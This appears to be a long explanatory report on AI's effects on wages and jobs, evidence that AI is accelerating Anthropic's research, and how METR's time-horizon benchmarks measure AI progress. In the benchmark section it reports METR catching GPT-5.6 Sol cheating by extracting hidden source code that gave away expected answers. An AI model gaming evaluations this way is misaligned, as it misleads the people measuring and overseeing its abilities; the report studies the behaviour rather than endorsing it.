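| | Contracts in a day | Lessons in a day | Contracts given up for each lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI system | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| One person | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

Each AI system is 50 times as productive as a person at drafting contracts and twice as productive at teaching lessons. The town wants 500 lessons a day. If AI teaches them all, it takes 50 of the 100 systems. The other 50 draft 2,500 contracts and the people draft 100, for a total of 2,600. If the people teach all the lessons instead, all 100 systems can draft contracts, and the town gets 5,000 contracts.

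In this example, people are worth hiring because they free AI systems for other work. If a contract sells for $10, an AI system that drafts 50 a day earns $500. Teaching the five lessons that a person teaches in a day would take it half a day, in which it could have earned $250 from contracts. A school would therefore pay a teacher up to $250 a day before switching to AI, while she would earn only $10 a day by drafting contracts.

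The example holds the number of AI systems fixed, but companies can build more, whereas Ricardo's countries couldn't copy their workers when wages were high. If companies build so many AI systems that one rents for $20 a day, a teacher can charge no more than $10. She still has a comparative advantage in teaching, but she may not be able to live on what it pays. Cheaper goods would help her, but food and housing could stay expensive, especially if data centers drove up the price of land and energy.

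Working with people might also take more effort than their labor is worth. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss whether AGI would have any reason to trade with people if people were like ants to it. AGI could gain by leaving some work to people, because it would have other uses for its time. But humans trade very little with ants, partly because it is hard to tell an ant what to do.

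Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) models the long-run effect of AGI on wages. In the model, a worker can earn no more than the cost of the computing power needed to replace her. Wages stay above zero and are higher on average than before AGI, but they stop growing with the economy. Labor's share of income therefore falls toward zero, and nearly all income goes to the owners of computers.

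Some of Restrepo's figures suggest this could take years. He puts the world's computing power at about $10^{21}$ operations per second and a human brain's at $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$. All the world's computers would then match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. If computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, as the stock of AI chips has recently, it would take roughly nine to thirteen years to match 8 billion brains. This estimate is very rough because AI already does many tasks with far less computing power than a brain is thought to use, and could replace people at those tasks much sooner.

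Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that full automation would make workers better off. In *Discussion*, their published reply to Restrepo, they note that he compares full automation with no automation. Today's workers already benefit from partial automation, so they could lose if the economy became fully automated. Owners of AI might also gain enough political power to keep wages below what Restrepo's model predicts.

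### Human service and physical work

Some customers want a person to do the work. People would be less interested in watching a robot win the 100 meters, and Thompson and colleagues argue that people pay partly to watch human athletes struggle. Jones also mentions art and music. Jobs like these could survive even if robots became better at every skill involved.

Restrepo thinks that in many services, high enough quality would outweigh this preference. He imagines an AI therapist that is as good as the best in the world, knows its patient perfectly and is available at any hour. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman medical system because it lacked the human touch. The medical example is convincing, since parents mostly want the child to recover. The therapist example is less convincing, because some people see a therapist partly to be understood by another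 person.

How many people could earn a living from this demand depends on how spending changes as incomes rise. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. He classes arts and hospitality as supplementary and expects their wages to stop rising. But if people always spent a tenth of their income on services from other people, and wouldn't accept machines as a substitute at any price, the pay for those services would grow with the economy. Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that people shift their spending toward health care, education and entertainment as they get richer. That supports the hope that human work will continue, but only in services where people would still insist on a human provider.

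Physical work is a more temporary obstacle. An AI that could do every office job would still need robots to rewire an old building or help a confused patient through the night. Restrepo assumes that computers will eventually control machines good enough for such work. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some of it for at least several decades.

Robots that work would also have to be cheap. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision systems could already do, which estimated that human workers would remain cheaper for some of them for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. For a small bakery, a custom vision system to check ingredients would cost far more than the few minutes of labor it takes an employee to glance at them. General-purpose AI weakens this example, because one model can serve many businesses, but each business may still have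 to buy and maintain the hardware.

### If people are no longer a bottleneck

All of these arguments except comparative advantage assume that AI or robots can't do some useful work or aren't given it. If machines could do everything, no human task would limit the economy, and investment could increase the number of workers directly. Ordinary investment gives each worker more equipment, and each addition helps less than the last because the number of people grows slowly. A factory that builds robot workers avoids this limit as long as it can get materials and energy.

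Suppose a $20,000 robot produces $50,000 worth of goods a year. If its owners spend a fifth of that on more robots, each robot funds half a new one every year. Even if a fifth of existing robots wear out annually, the number of robots grows by 30% a year, compared with about 1% for the human population in Jones and Tonetti's model. If robots cost $200,000 instead, the same investment adds only 5% a year, which is less than the 20% that wear out, so the number of robots falls. So even if robots can do all human work, growth will be fast only if they produce a lot relative to their cost.

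Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, has studied this possibility in several models. In one, built with Donghyun Suh, wages depend on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. If there is no limit and enough tasks are very complex, people always have work and wages can rise forever. If there is a limit and AI reaches it, wages collapse. They can also fall earlier if automation frees workers faster than investment creates uses for them. Korinek has also worked with Tom Davidson on growth with automated research. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a recent model by Davidson and colleagues can produce explosive growth even with bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

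In Epoch AI's growth model, GATE, spending on chips improves AI, better AI automates more tasks, and the resulting growth leads to more spending on chips. Jones and Tonetti include it among the works that raise the possibility of explosive growth, but they note that these works describe what could happen in theory and don't measure how automation has affected past growth. This criticism is fair because the models mostly show what follows from full automation and provide much less evidence that it is near.

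In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu consider slow automation one of the more compelling objections to explosive growth. If full automation makes the world economy 100 times as large, growth averages about 58% a year if the process takes ten years and about 4.7% if it takes a century. They still think slow automation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because most of the gain could come at the end, when AI takes over the last tasks and removes the last bottlenecks. In this argument, as in the weak-link model, the tasks not yet automated hold back growth. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement between economists and AI optimists largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

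Even after full automation, other resources can be scarce. Thompson and colleagues give the example of rare earth minerals, and Conversable Economist gives the example of land. AI can find better ways to use both, but it can't produce more land. Computing power also may not keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Thompson and colleagues show that the yearly improvement in ordinary processors fell from 52% around the turn of the century to 4% in 2015–2018, although in AI, better algorithms have made up for much of this slowdown. Restrepo himself expects economic growth to follow the growth of computing power and rejects the idea of an infinite explosion.

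### What has happened to jobs and output

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on employment, using American payroll records from January 2021 to June 2026. Its main sample follows the same firms throughout and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The paper divides occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with, and compares employment in each group since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

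There was no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

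Firms mainly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, with no similar pattern where people mostly use it to help with their own work. One explanation, which fits the idea of jobs as bundles, is that beginners do more of the work that can be learned from a textbook, which AI does well, while experienced workers rely more on judgment gained from practice.

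Critics of the original 2025 study offered other explanations. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. Another possibility is that remote work makes beginners harder to train, so companies hire fewer of them for jobs that people can do at home, which are often the same jobs that AI can do.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing the most and least exposed occupations in a sample of firms that goes back to 2018. Young workers' employment fell by about 18 percentage points more in the most exposed group. Adjusting for interest rates left this gap almost unchanged, and adjusting for how much people in each occupation work from home reduced it to about 15 points. Remote work may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

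When the researchers adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap shrank much more, to 9 points. With all three adjustments, it was 8 points and no longer statistically significant. This could mean that something else has hurt demand for young graduates, or that the adjustment removes part of AI's effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach. The occupations had also diverged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, says other researchers have found less hiring of young people in exposed jobs in both the United States and Britain.

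In a study of software production, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. Weak links could explain the difference. If writing code took a little over a third of the effort behind a release, and testing, design and deciding what to build took as long as before, then writing code 2.8 times as fast would allow about 30% more releases. But programmers may also have used AI to write a lot of code that nobody needed to release.

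## The evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research

Programmers who use AI can write far more code but release only a little more software, so heavy use of AI inside a company doesn't prove that its research is going faster. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most thorough attempt yet to measure the speed of the research itself. METR concluded that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to, and that most of the extra speed probably comes from AI. Skeptics dispute both claims, but the claim about AI's role is much harder for outsiders to check.

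### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. thezvi reports that Anthropic showed them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, though not about the most sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but AI companies give it access to their models.

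METR had reasons to expect a small speedup. If ideas get harder to find, and if much of AI's progress comes from larger training runs, a big speedup requires a remarkable increase in something else. But after seeing the internal data, most of the people on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They limit this conclusion to well-specified tasks, and say they wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3x or 3x.

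METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't causing the current acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers this number very uncertain. The estimate also applies only to the present, as METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. Rodriguez explains that a hiring spree, a batch of new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but would not account for how long it has lasted.

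METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, of computing power for training or experiments, or of better algorithms. It found no significant ones. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, so it isn't confident about this either.

Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information from the roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its conclusions freely and say where they depended on missing material. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining what drives the speedup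 could help other companies go faster too. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

The redactions matter most for the 80% figure. METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it. So even someone with full access would have had to rely heavily on judgment, and outside readers have to rely on METR's judgment.

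The public evidence about what caused the acceleration is fairly thin. Researchers told METR that AI had sped up their areas a lot, and one said that promising directions had emerged because people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." They described AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that it would soon contribute more on its own. The acceleration also began around when Claude became able to write code for hours at a time, but this is weaker evidence because METR thinks other causes mattered a lot at exactly that time.

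### How much faster the scores are rising

The main public evidence about speed is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR repeated the analysis using different statistical methods, using different benchmarks, and leaving out some models, and almost always found that the pace had roughly doubled.

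Those checks reduce the risk that the result is an accident of method, but they don't rule out a problem with the index itself. The AECI mostly measures tasks that are easy to grade. As thezvi explains in *Claude Mythos #3*, it also includes benchmarks that aren't public, so outsiders can't reproduce it exactly. METR acknowledges that the index may exaggerate real improvement, and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast by comparison. The index could also understate improvement. METR points out that AI's progress on mathematics benchmarks hasn't sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

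Toby Ord reads the same scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and larger runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. When he allows for such a jump, the scores rise only about 1.4 times as fast as before. This matters for forecasting because a company can't expect another such jump until it builds another much larger model. But a jump alone would leave later models improving at the old rate, so even on Ord's reading something else has made progress about 40% faster.

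Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores are only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish, not the main reason for its conclusion. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Shlegeris's reply is a good reason not to treat 1.4 as a refutation, but it can't persuade anyone who doesn't already trust METR's judgment.

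### Why the public scores show less

The public version of the index shows no comparable break. The best score by any company rose about 14 to 16 points a year through September 2026, roughly the same pace as the year before. Epoch AI scores GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) at 167.

Some of the gain may have come from Anthropic catching up. Ramez Naam converted the Mythos score to the public scale and found that Claude models had gone from well below OpenAI's to slightly ahead of them, with no acceleration at the frontier. Ryan Greenblatt disputed that this analysis was meaningful. In thezvi's view, the comparison was informative, but the right test of a trend is to compare Claude with earlier Claude models, which had the same weaknesses on the index. That is the right way to judge whether Anthropic has sped up, but judging whether AI has sped up the whole field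 also requires knowing how much of the gain came from catching up, which is usually easier than moving the frontier.

The choice of models can therefore change whether capabilities appear to have accelerated. Epoch AI tests for acceleration with data prepared in several ways, such as using only models that set a new record or only the leading companies' main numbered releases. A company that is behind but improving quickly won't appear in a series of records until it takes the lead.

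Unreleased models could explain the rest. According to The Indian Express, METR's data included three unreleased models, which it calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that finished training between July and October. These models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate, which thezvi says is a possible argument if one looks only at public models. They also account for most of the difference between METR's figure of 1.9 and the figure of about 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which describes that model's abilities and risks.

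Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 15 points a year, about as much as the public frontier. At 1.9 times that rate, they would gain 28.5. If they had started several points behind OpenAI's models, some of the extra 13.5 points would have gone into catching up, and the rest could be in models that nobody outside the company has tested. The public and private figures are therefore compatible, but outsiders can't yet confirm the part of the acceleration that depends on unreleased models.

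Anthropic's own estimates have also varied:

| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Less than 2 times | The company's own assessment |
| METR's calculation for August | 1.97 times | Anthropic's private data |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 times | The company's own assessment |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times | Scores without the newest internal models |
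| METR's assessment, October | 1.9 times | Scores including those models |
| Ord's adjustment | About 1.4 times | Scores after allowing for a jump with Mythos |

None of these amounts to a clear, sustained doubling, and the company didn't claim one in its September system card. But the August figures show how much a public statement can leave out. "Less than a factor of 2" is true of 1.97, but few readers would have guessed that the number was so close to 2. KSL also reports that METR reviewed a private version of the August report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration overall.

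### Anthropic's threshold

The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters for Anthropic because its safety policy commits it to stronger precautions once AI has dramatically accelerated its progress. Cotra explains that this threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly AI's work on research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

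Cotra thinks METR's evidence shows that Anthropic has already met both conditions. Since the policy counts expected progress, a company at 1.9 and still accelerating could meet the first condition before its scores reach 2. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic said in a later filing for its stock market listing that it had now met the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models.

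This is significant evidence because Anthropic knows what METR had to leave out and could face legal trouble for misleading investors. The company has a reason to deny crossing the threshold, since crossing it requires expensive work on security and monitoring. But as a company selling shares, it may also benefit if buyers think its technology is accelerating. McCandlish was more cautious than the filing. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research.

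### What researchers say about their own work

The most dramatic figure comes from Anthropic, whose employees reported in October a 12-fold gain in productivity with the company's strongest internal model. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. But the figures come from informal polls on Slack, the messaging service the company uses, and Tadepalli says people answered by clicking on emoji.

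METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers and partly because one person's speedup isn't the same as the company's. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticized a more formal survey of the company's staff. It said the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

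People also tend to report much larger gains in speed than in the value of their work. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median reported gain was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the question. On one question about value, respondents estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR suspects that they were thinking of its earlier findings that people misjudge how much AI helps them.

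The doubling since Mythos 5 is also hard to interpret, because people may be more excited about a new model than they were about the last one, and may use it for projects they would never have started without AI. The polls are probably better evidence that AI is helping more than of how much it helps.

### From labor uplift to overall acceleration

Greenblatt's model in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* can be used to compare these reports with METR's estimate. He defines a labor uplift of 4 as the point where a company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having no AI but employees who each do four hours of work in an hour. This speedup applies to meetings and thinking as well as coding. It is worth much more than having four times as many employees, because people have to coordinate and some steps have to happen in order.

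The model has two steps. Labor and experiment compute together determine how fast the company improves its algorithms. Better algorithms then supply about two thirds of AI progress, and larger training runs supply the other third. If $L$ is labor uplift and $C$ is experiment compute relative to its old trend, then

$$\text{acceleration} = \tfrac{2}{3}\,L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45} + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The final third doesn't change because the formula assumes that training compute keeps growing at its usual rate.

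The simpler formula $L^{0.55}$ leaves out the second step, so it describes the speed of research on algorithms and overstates the effect on overall AI progress. With both steps included, doubling the pace of overall progress takes a labor uplift of about 5.3 instead of 3.5. The 1.7-fold acceleration that the AI Futures Project attributes to AI would take an uplift of about 3.7 instead of 2.6.

Greenblatt isn't sure of the exponents. He considers 0.3 or 0.7 for labor somewhat plausible, with compute taking the rest. If experiment compute has stayed on trend, the estimates of labor uplift give these results:

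| Labor uplift | Where it comes from | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Tadepalli's inference from OpenAI's staff survey | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| 2.5 | Growth in the code that Anthropic merged, up to mid-2026 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff on Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 7 | Tadepalli's earlier assumption | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
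| 12 | Anthropic staff on an internal model, October 2026 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 |

With Greenblatt's preferred exponent, an overall acceleration of 1.9 requires an uplift of about 4.7. If the employees' estimate of 12 were accurate, progress should be almost three times as fast as before, which is above METR's confidence interval. An uplift of 1.3, the figure from OpenAI's survey, would hardly be noticeable in the scores. Depending on the exponent, an uplift of 12 can give an acceleration anywhere from 1.7 to 4.1, but with an uplift of 1.3 no exponent in the table comes close to METR's estimate.

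Greenblatt's own estimate was initially near the low end. In the spring he thought an uplift of 4 very unlikely and put the real figure at about 1.55, which his model converts to an overall acceleration of about 1.2. He also disagreed with Anthropic about how much uplift it would take to double the overall pace. The company had said roughly ten times what it was then observing, or about 40 if its fourfold figure is taken at face value. After METR's assessment, Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong, and Rodriguez reports that he now sees a much greater chance of superintelligence within one to two years.

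Cotra works in the opposite direction, from the doubling to the uplift it would require. If better algorithms account for two thirds of progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall pace, and if they account for half, 3 times as fast. Because METR's estimate is uncertain and AI isn't the only cause, she uses a range of 2 to 3 for the speedup in algorithms. She gives labor and experiment compute equal importance, so the labor uplift has to be the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9.

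She then allows for the easy discoveries that the faster research has already used up. Anthropic can't hire people much faster, so AI has to provide more and more help just to maintain the new pace. That brings her estimate of the uplift needed today to perhaps 10, although she says much more or much less is plausible. She describes an uplift of 10 as a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside.

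Cotra finds this surprisingly close to the employees' 12. The agreement would be more impressive if METR had more confidence in the polls. Her calculation also assumes that AI caused most of the speedup, so it shows how large the uplift would have to be if that were true. Someone who finds an uplift of 10 implausible could use the same arithmetic to argue that something else must have caused much of the acceleration.

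### Tadepalli's case against a large uplift

The economist Karthik Tadepalli makes this argument. He first tried to check METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but came away convinced and wrote an explanation of the report that largely confirmed it. On 22 November he published second thoughts, mainly about how much of the speedup comes from AI.

His most important objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but not in the compute used to test ideas. Suppose Anthropic now has twice as much experiment compute as its old trend would have given it. In Greenblatt's model, that makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI gives researchers no help.

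Tadepalli thinks it extremely likely that Anthropic's experiment compute grew faster than trend, because more productive researchers can make better use of additional experiments. If AI has made Anthropic's staff much faster, the company would be foolish not to give them more chips. So the larger the true labor uplift, the less plausible it is that experiment compute stayed on trend. He expects the labor uplift and the extra compute to be about equally important.

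This effect can be large. If experiment compute is twice its trend, an overall acceleration of 1.9 requires a labor uplift of about 2.7, rather than the 4.7 required if compute stays on trend. That is close to the 2.5 estimated from Anthropic's code. An uplift of 2.5 gives an acceleration of only 1.4 on its own, but with twice the experiment compute it gives 1.84. This is almost exactly what METR measured, and it doesn't require anyone to work 10 times as fast.

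In that example, AI would be responsible for between 50% and 70% of the additional speed, depending on whether one counts its effect before or after that of the extra compute. So AI could still be the largest single cause even if Tadepalli's objection is right. But the doubling of experiment compute is a guess. Anthropic hasn't published the actual figure, though METR may have seen it. Any chips the company uses for experiments also can't be used to serve customers or train the next model.

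Whether the extra compute should count as a separate cause is also debatable. If Anthropic moved chips to experiments because AI had made experiments more valuable, then AI indirectly caused the whole acceleration. The distinction still matters for forecasting, because a company eventually runs out of chips to move, while better models might keep raising labor uplift.

### What people would give up for their AI

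Tadepalli also tests whether a labor uplift of 7, which he had used in his first article, is believable. He had calculated then that it would make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. (The formula above gives 2.3, so he may have allowed for ideas becoming harder to find.) He asks what a company would sacrifice to keep an AI that valuable. With Greenblatt's exponents, losing an uplift of 7 does as much damage as cutting experiment compute to

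$$7^{-0.55/0.45} \approx 0.09$$

of its level, a loss of 91%. Tadepalli's corresponding figure for staff is 98%. This fits the assumption that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size, since $1/7^2$ is about 0.02. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree that they would rather lose 98% of their colleagues than their best AI.

OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind. By Tadepalli's account, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. The same assumptions turn those answers into labor uplifts of

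$$0.7^{-0.45/0.55} \approx 1.34 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.6^{-1/2} \approx 1.29$$

which is where his figure of about 1.3 comes from. It implies that AI has made overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Tadepalli thinks the true uplift is higher than 1.3, but not by much.

This seems a better way to ask about uplift than a poll about speed, because it makes people think about a trade they might face. Tadepalli gives his own work as an example of how speed can mislead. He wrote his review of METR's report in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a full workweek without AI, a fivefold speedup, but he knows that this burst of work wasn't typical of his job. He also suspects that asking for a multiple encourages large answers, since someone who clicks on "12x" might hesitate to claim to be 1,100% more productive.

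The figure of 1.3 excludes whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave the researchers, because they compared the best current AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI. That omission probably doesn't justify the large estimates, however. METR's 1.9 is also a comparison with a time when researchers had some help from AI, and GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, shortly after that baseline period ended. Explaining the acceleration since then mostly requires uplift added since then, and 1.3 is far below 4.7.

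A more serious limitation is that the survey's answers come from OpenAI, not Anthropic. An acceleration of 1.10 to 1.12 would fit OpenAI's own finding that its rate of progress had increased only a little, so the survey may be accurate about OpenAI and still be a poor guide to Anthropic. But anyone who argues this has to explain why Anthropic would get so much more help from AI than a competitor whose models are about as good.

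### Google DeepMind's return

Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind's progress as a reason for doubt. If helpful internal models were now decisive, companies with weaker ones should fall further behind. Six months before he wrote, DeepMind's leading public model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was far weaker than Anthropic's Mythos Preview or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. By November, DeepMind's new models, Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon, were doing very well on benchmarks. Tadepalli says he hasn't seen a good explanation of how the company caught up if its internal AI was worse.

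DeepMind's recovery is evidence against the idea that a small lead in AI research quickly becomes impossible to overcome. It is weaker evidence about how much AI is helping at Anthropic. A company that is behind can copy ideas that others have shown to work, and DeepMind may have had more computing power or may have been speeding up its own research with AI. The public comparison also leaves out Anthropic's newest models. Tadepalli accepts that DeepMind is probably still behind internally, but argues that the closing of the public gap still counts against a decisive lead.

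He adds that DeepMind's published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic. This agrees with Naam's skeptical reading of the two companies' internal data. He makes little use of Anthropic's data because the company hasn't released anything as detailed.

Anthropic's best-known published figure is that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research work in August. The figure comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it measures who does the work, not how much faster the work goes. A model could lead a quarter of the projects because it is very good at research, or because the company now starts many small projects that are easy to hand over. Under Greenblatt's definition, projects add much to labor uplift only if researchers would otherwise have spent their own time on them, or would have given up compute or colleagues to get them done.

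## What benchmarks show about real work

Most of the evidence that AI progress is speeding up comes from test scores, and skeptics argue that tests are a poor sample of work. Test makers need tasks that an agent can finish alone and a program can grade, so tests tend to consist of short, clearly specified tasks with a right answer. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that tasks in real workplaces depend on other people, goals change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. If AI is improving mainly at tasks with clear answers, its scores exaggerate how close it is to doing anyone's job, including an AI researcher's.

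### From human hours to a curve

Much of this argument is about METR's time horizon. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful human times, so if one contractor needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task. An agent then tries each task six times. If $h$ is the 50% horizon, the curve that METR fits to the results gives the agent's chance of completing a task of length $t$ as

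$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{k}}$$

where $k$ measures how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer.

The 50% and 80% readings can be far apart. On the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, notes that GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% shrinks to 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points make $k$ about 0.8 and determine the rest of the curve:

| GPT-5's chance of success | Length of task |
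|---|---|
| 99% | 30 seconds |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 20% | 12.5 hours |

The 99% row is an extrapolation, since METR would need many more short tasks to measure it. But the table shows why people can disagree about whether the same model is ready for work. A programmer who can test the result in a minute can use an agent that fails half the time, while someone who can't check it needs an agent that rarely fails.

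The two readings have grown at similar rates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With newer data, *METR Time Horizons* puts the growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The post forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of computing spending.

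In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's measure is almost no help in judging whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. Its tasks don't involve other agents, few require using a scarce resource sparingly, and few penalize mistakes. He also objects that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers.

Errors in the human completion times would change the estimated task length in hours more than its growth rate, as long as they affected old and new models alike. Automatic scoring is a more serious problem. METR found that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it. Companies have also trained their models heavily on work that a program can grade, so scores on such tasks could rise faster than the quality of the work.

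METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for similar trends outside software, including in self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found exponential growth there too, though the data were less reliable and the horizons differed greatly in length. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If the horizons in two fields both grow tenfold a year, the field whose horizon is a hundred times shorter is two years behind.

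### When the tasks ran out

METR can measure an agent's horizon only if the agent fails some of the tasks. After METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer. The following month, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," David Rein of METR wrote, as Lee reports.

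In June, cheating made the measurement even less certain. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffolding. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
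| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success is wrong if the aim is to predict performance at work, where there is usually no hidden answer to copy. But counting it as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding those attempts leaves METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which is why the second interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

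On 20 November 2026, METR released results from a harder suite with much longer tasks, in the post by Kinniment and colleagues. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. He gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, so the expected slowdown had not yet appeared.

The new suite also tests judgment, and the models did much worse on those tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Skeptics predicted this pattern, but designing a useful evaluation is hard for people too, so the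 first result would be more informative if we knew how often human outsiders succeed.

### Two trials with working developers

In early 2025, METR took a more direct approach with a randomized trial of 16 experienced open-source developers. They worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterward believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* mentions this result alongside the exponential growth in METR's benchmark.

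The slowdown finding is out of date, because the developers used models from early 2025 that could not work alone for long. The gap between what the developers believed and what happened still matters, because much of the evidence about AI's usefulness is self-reported.

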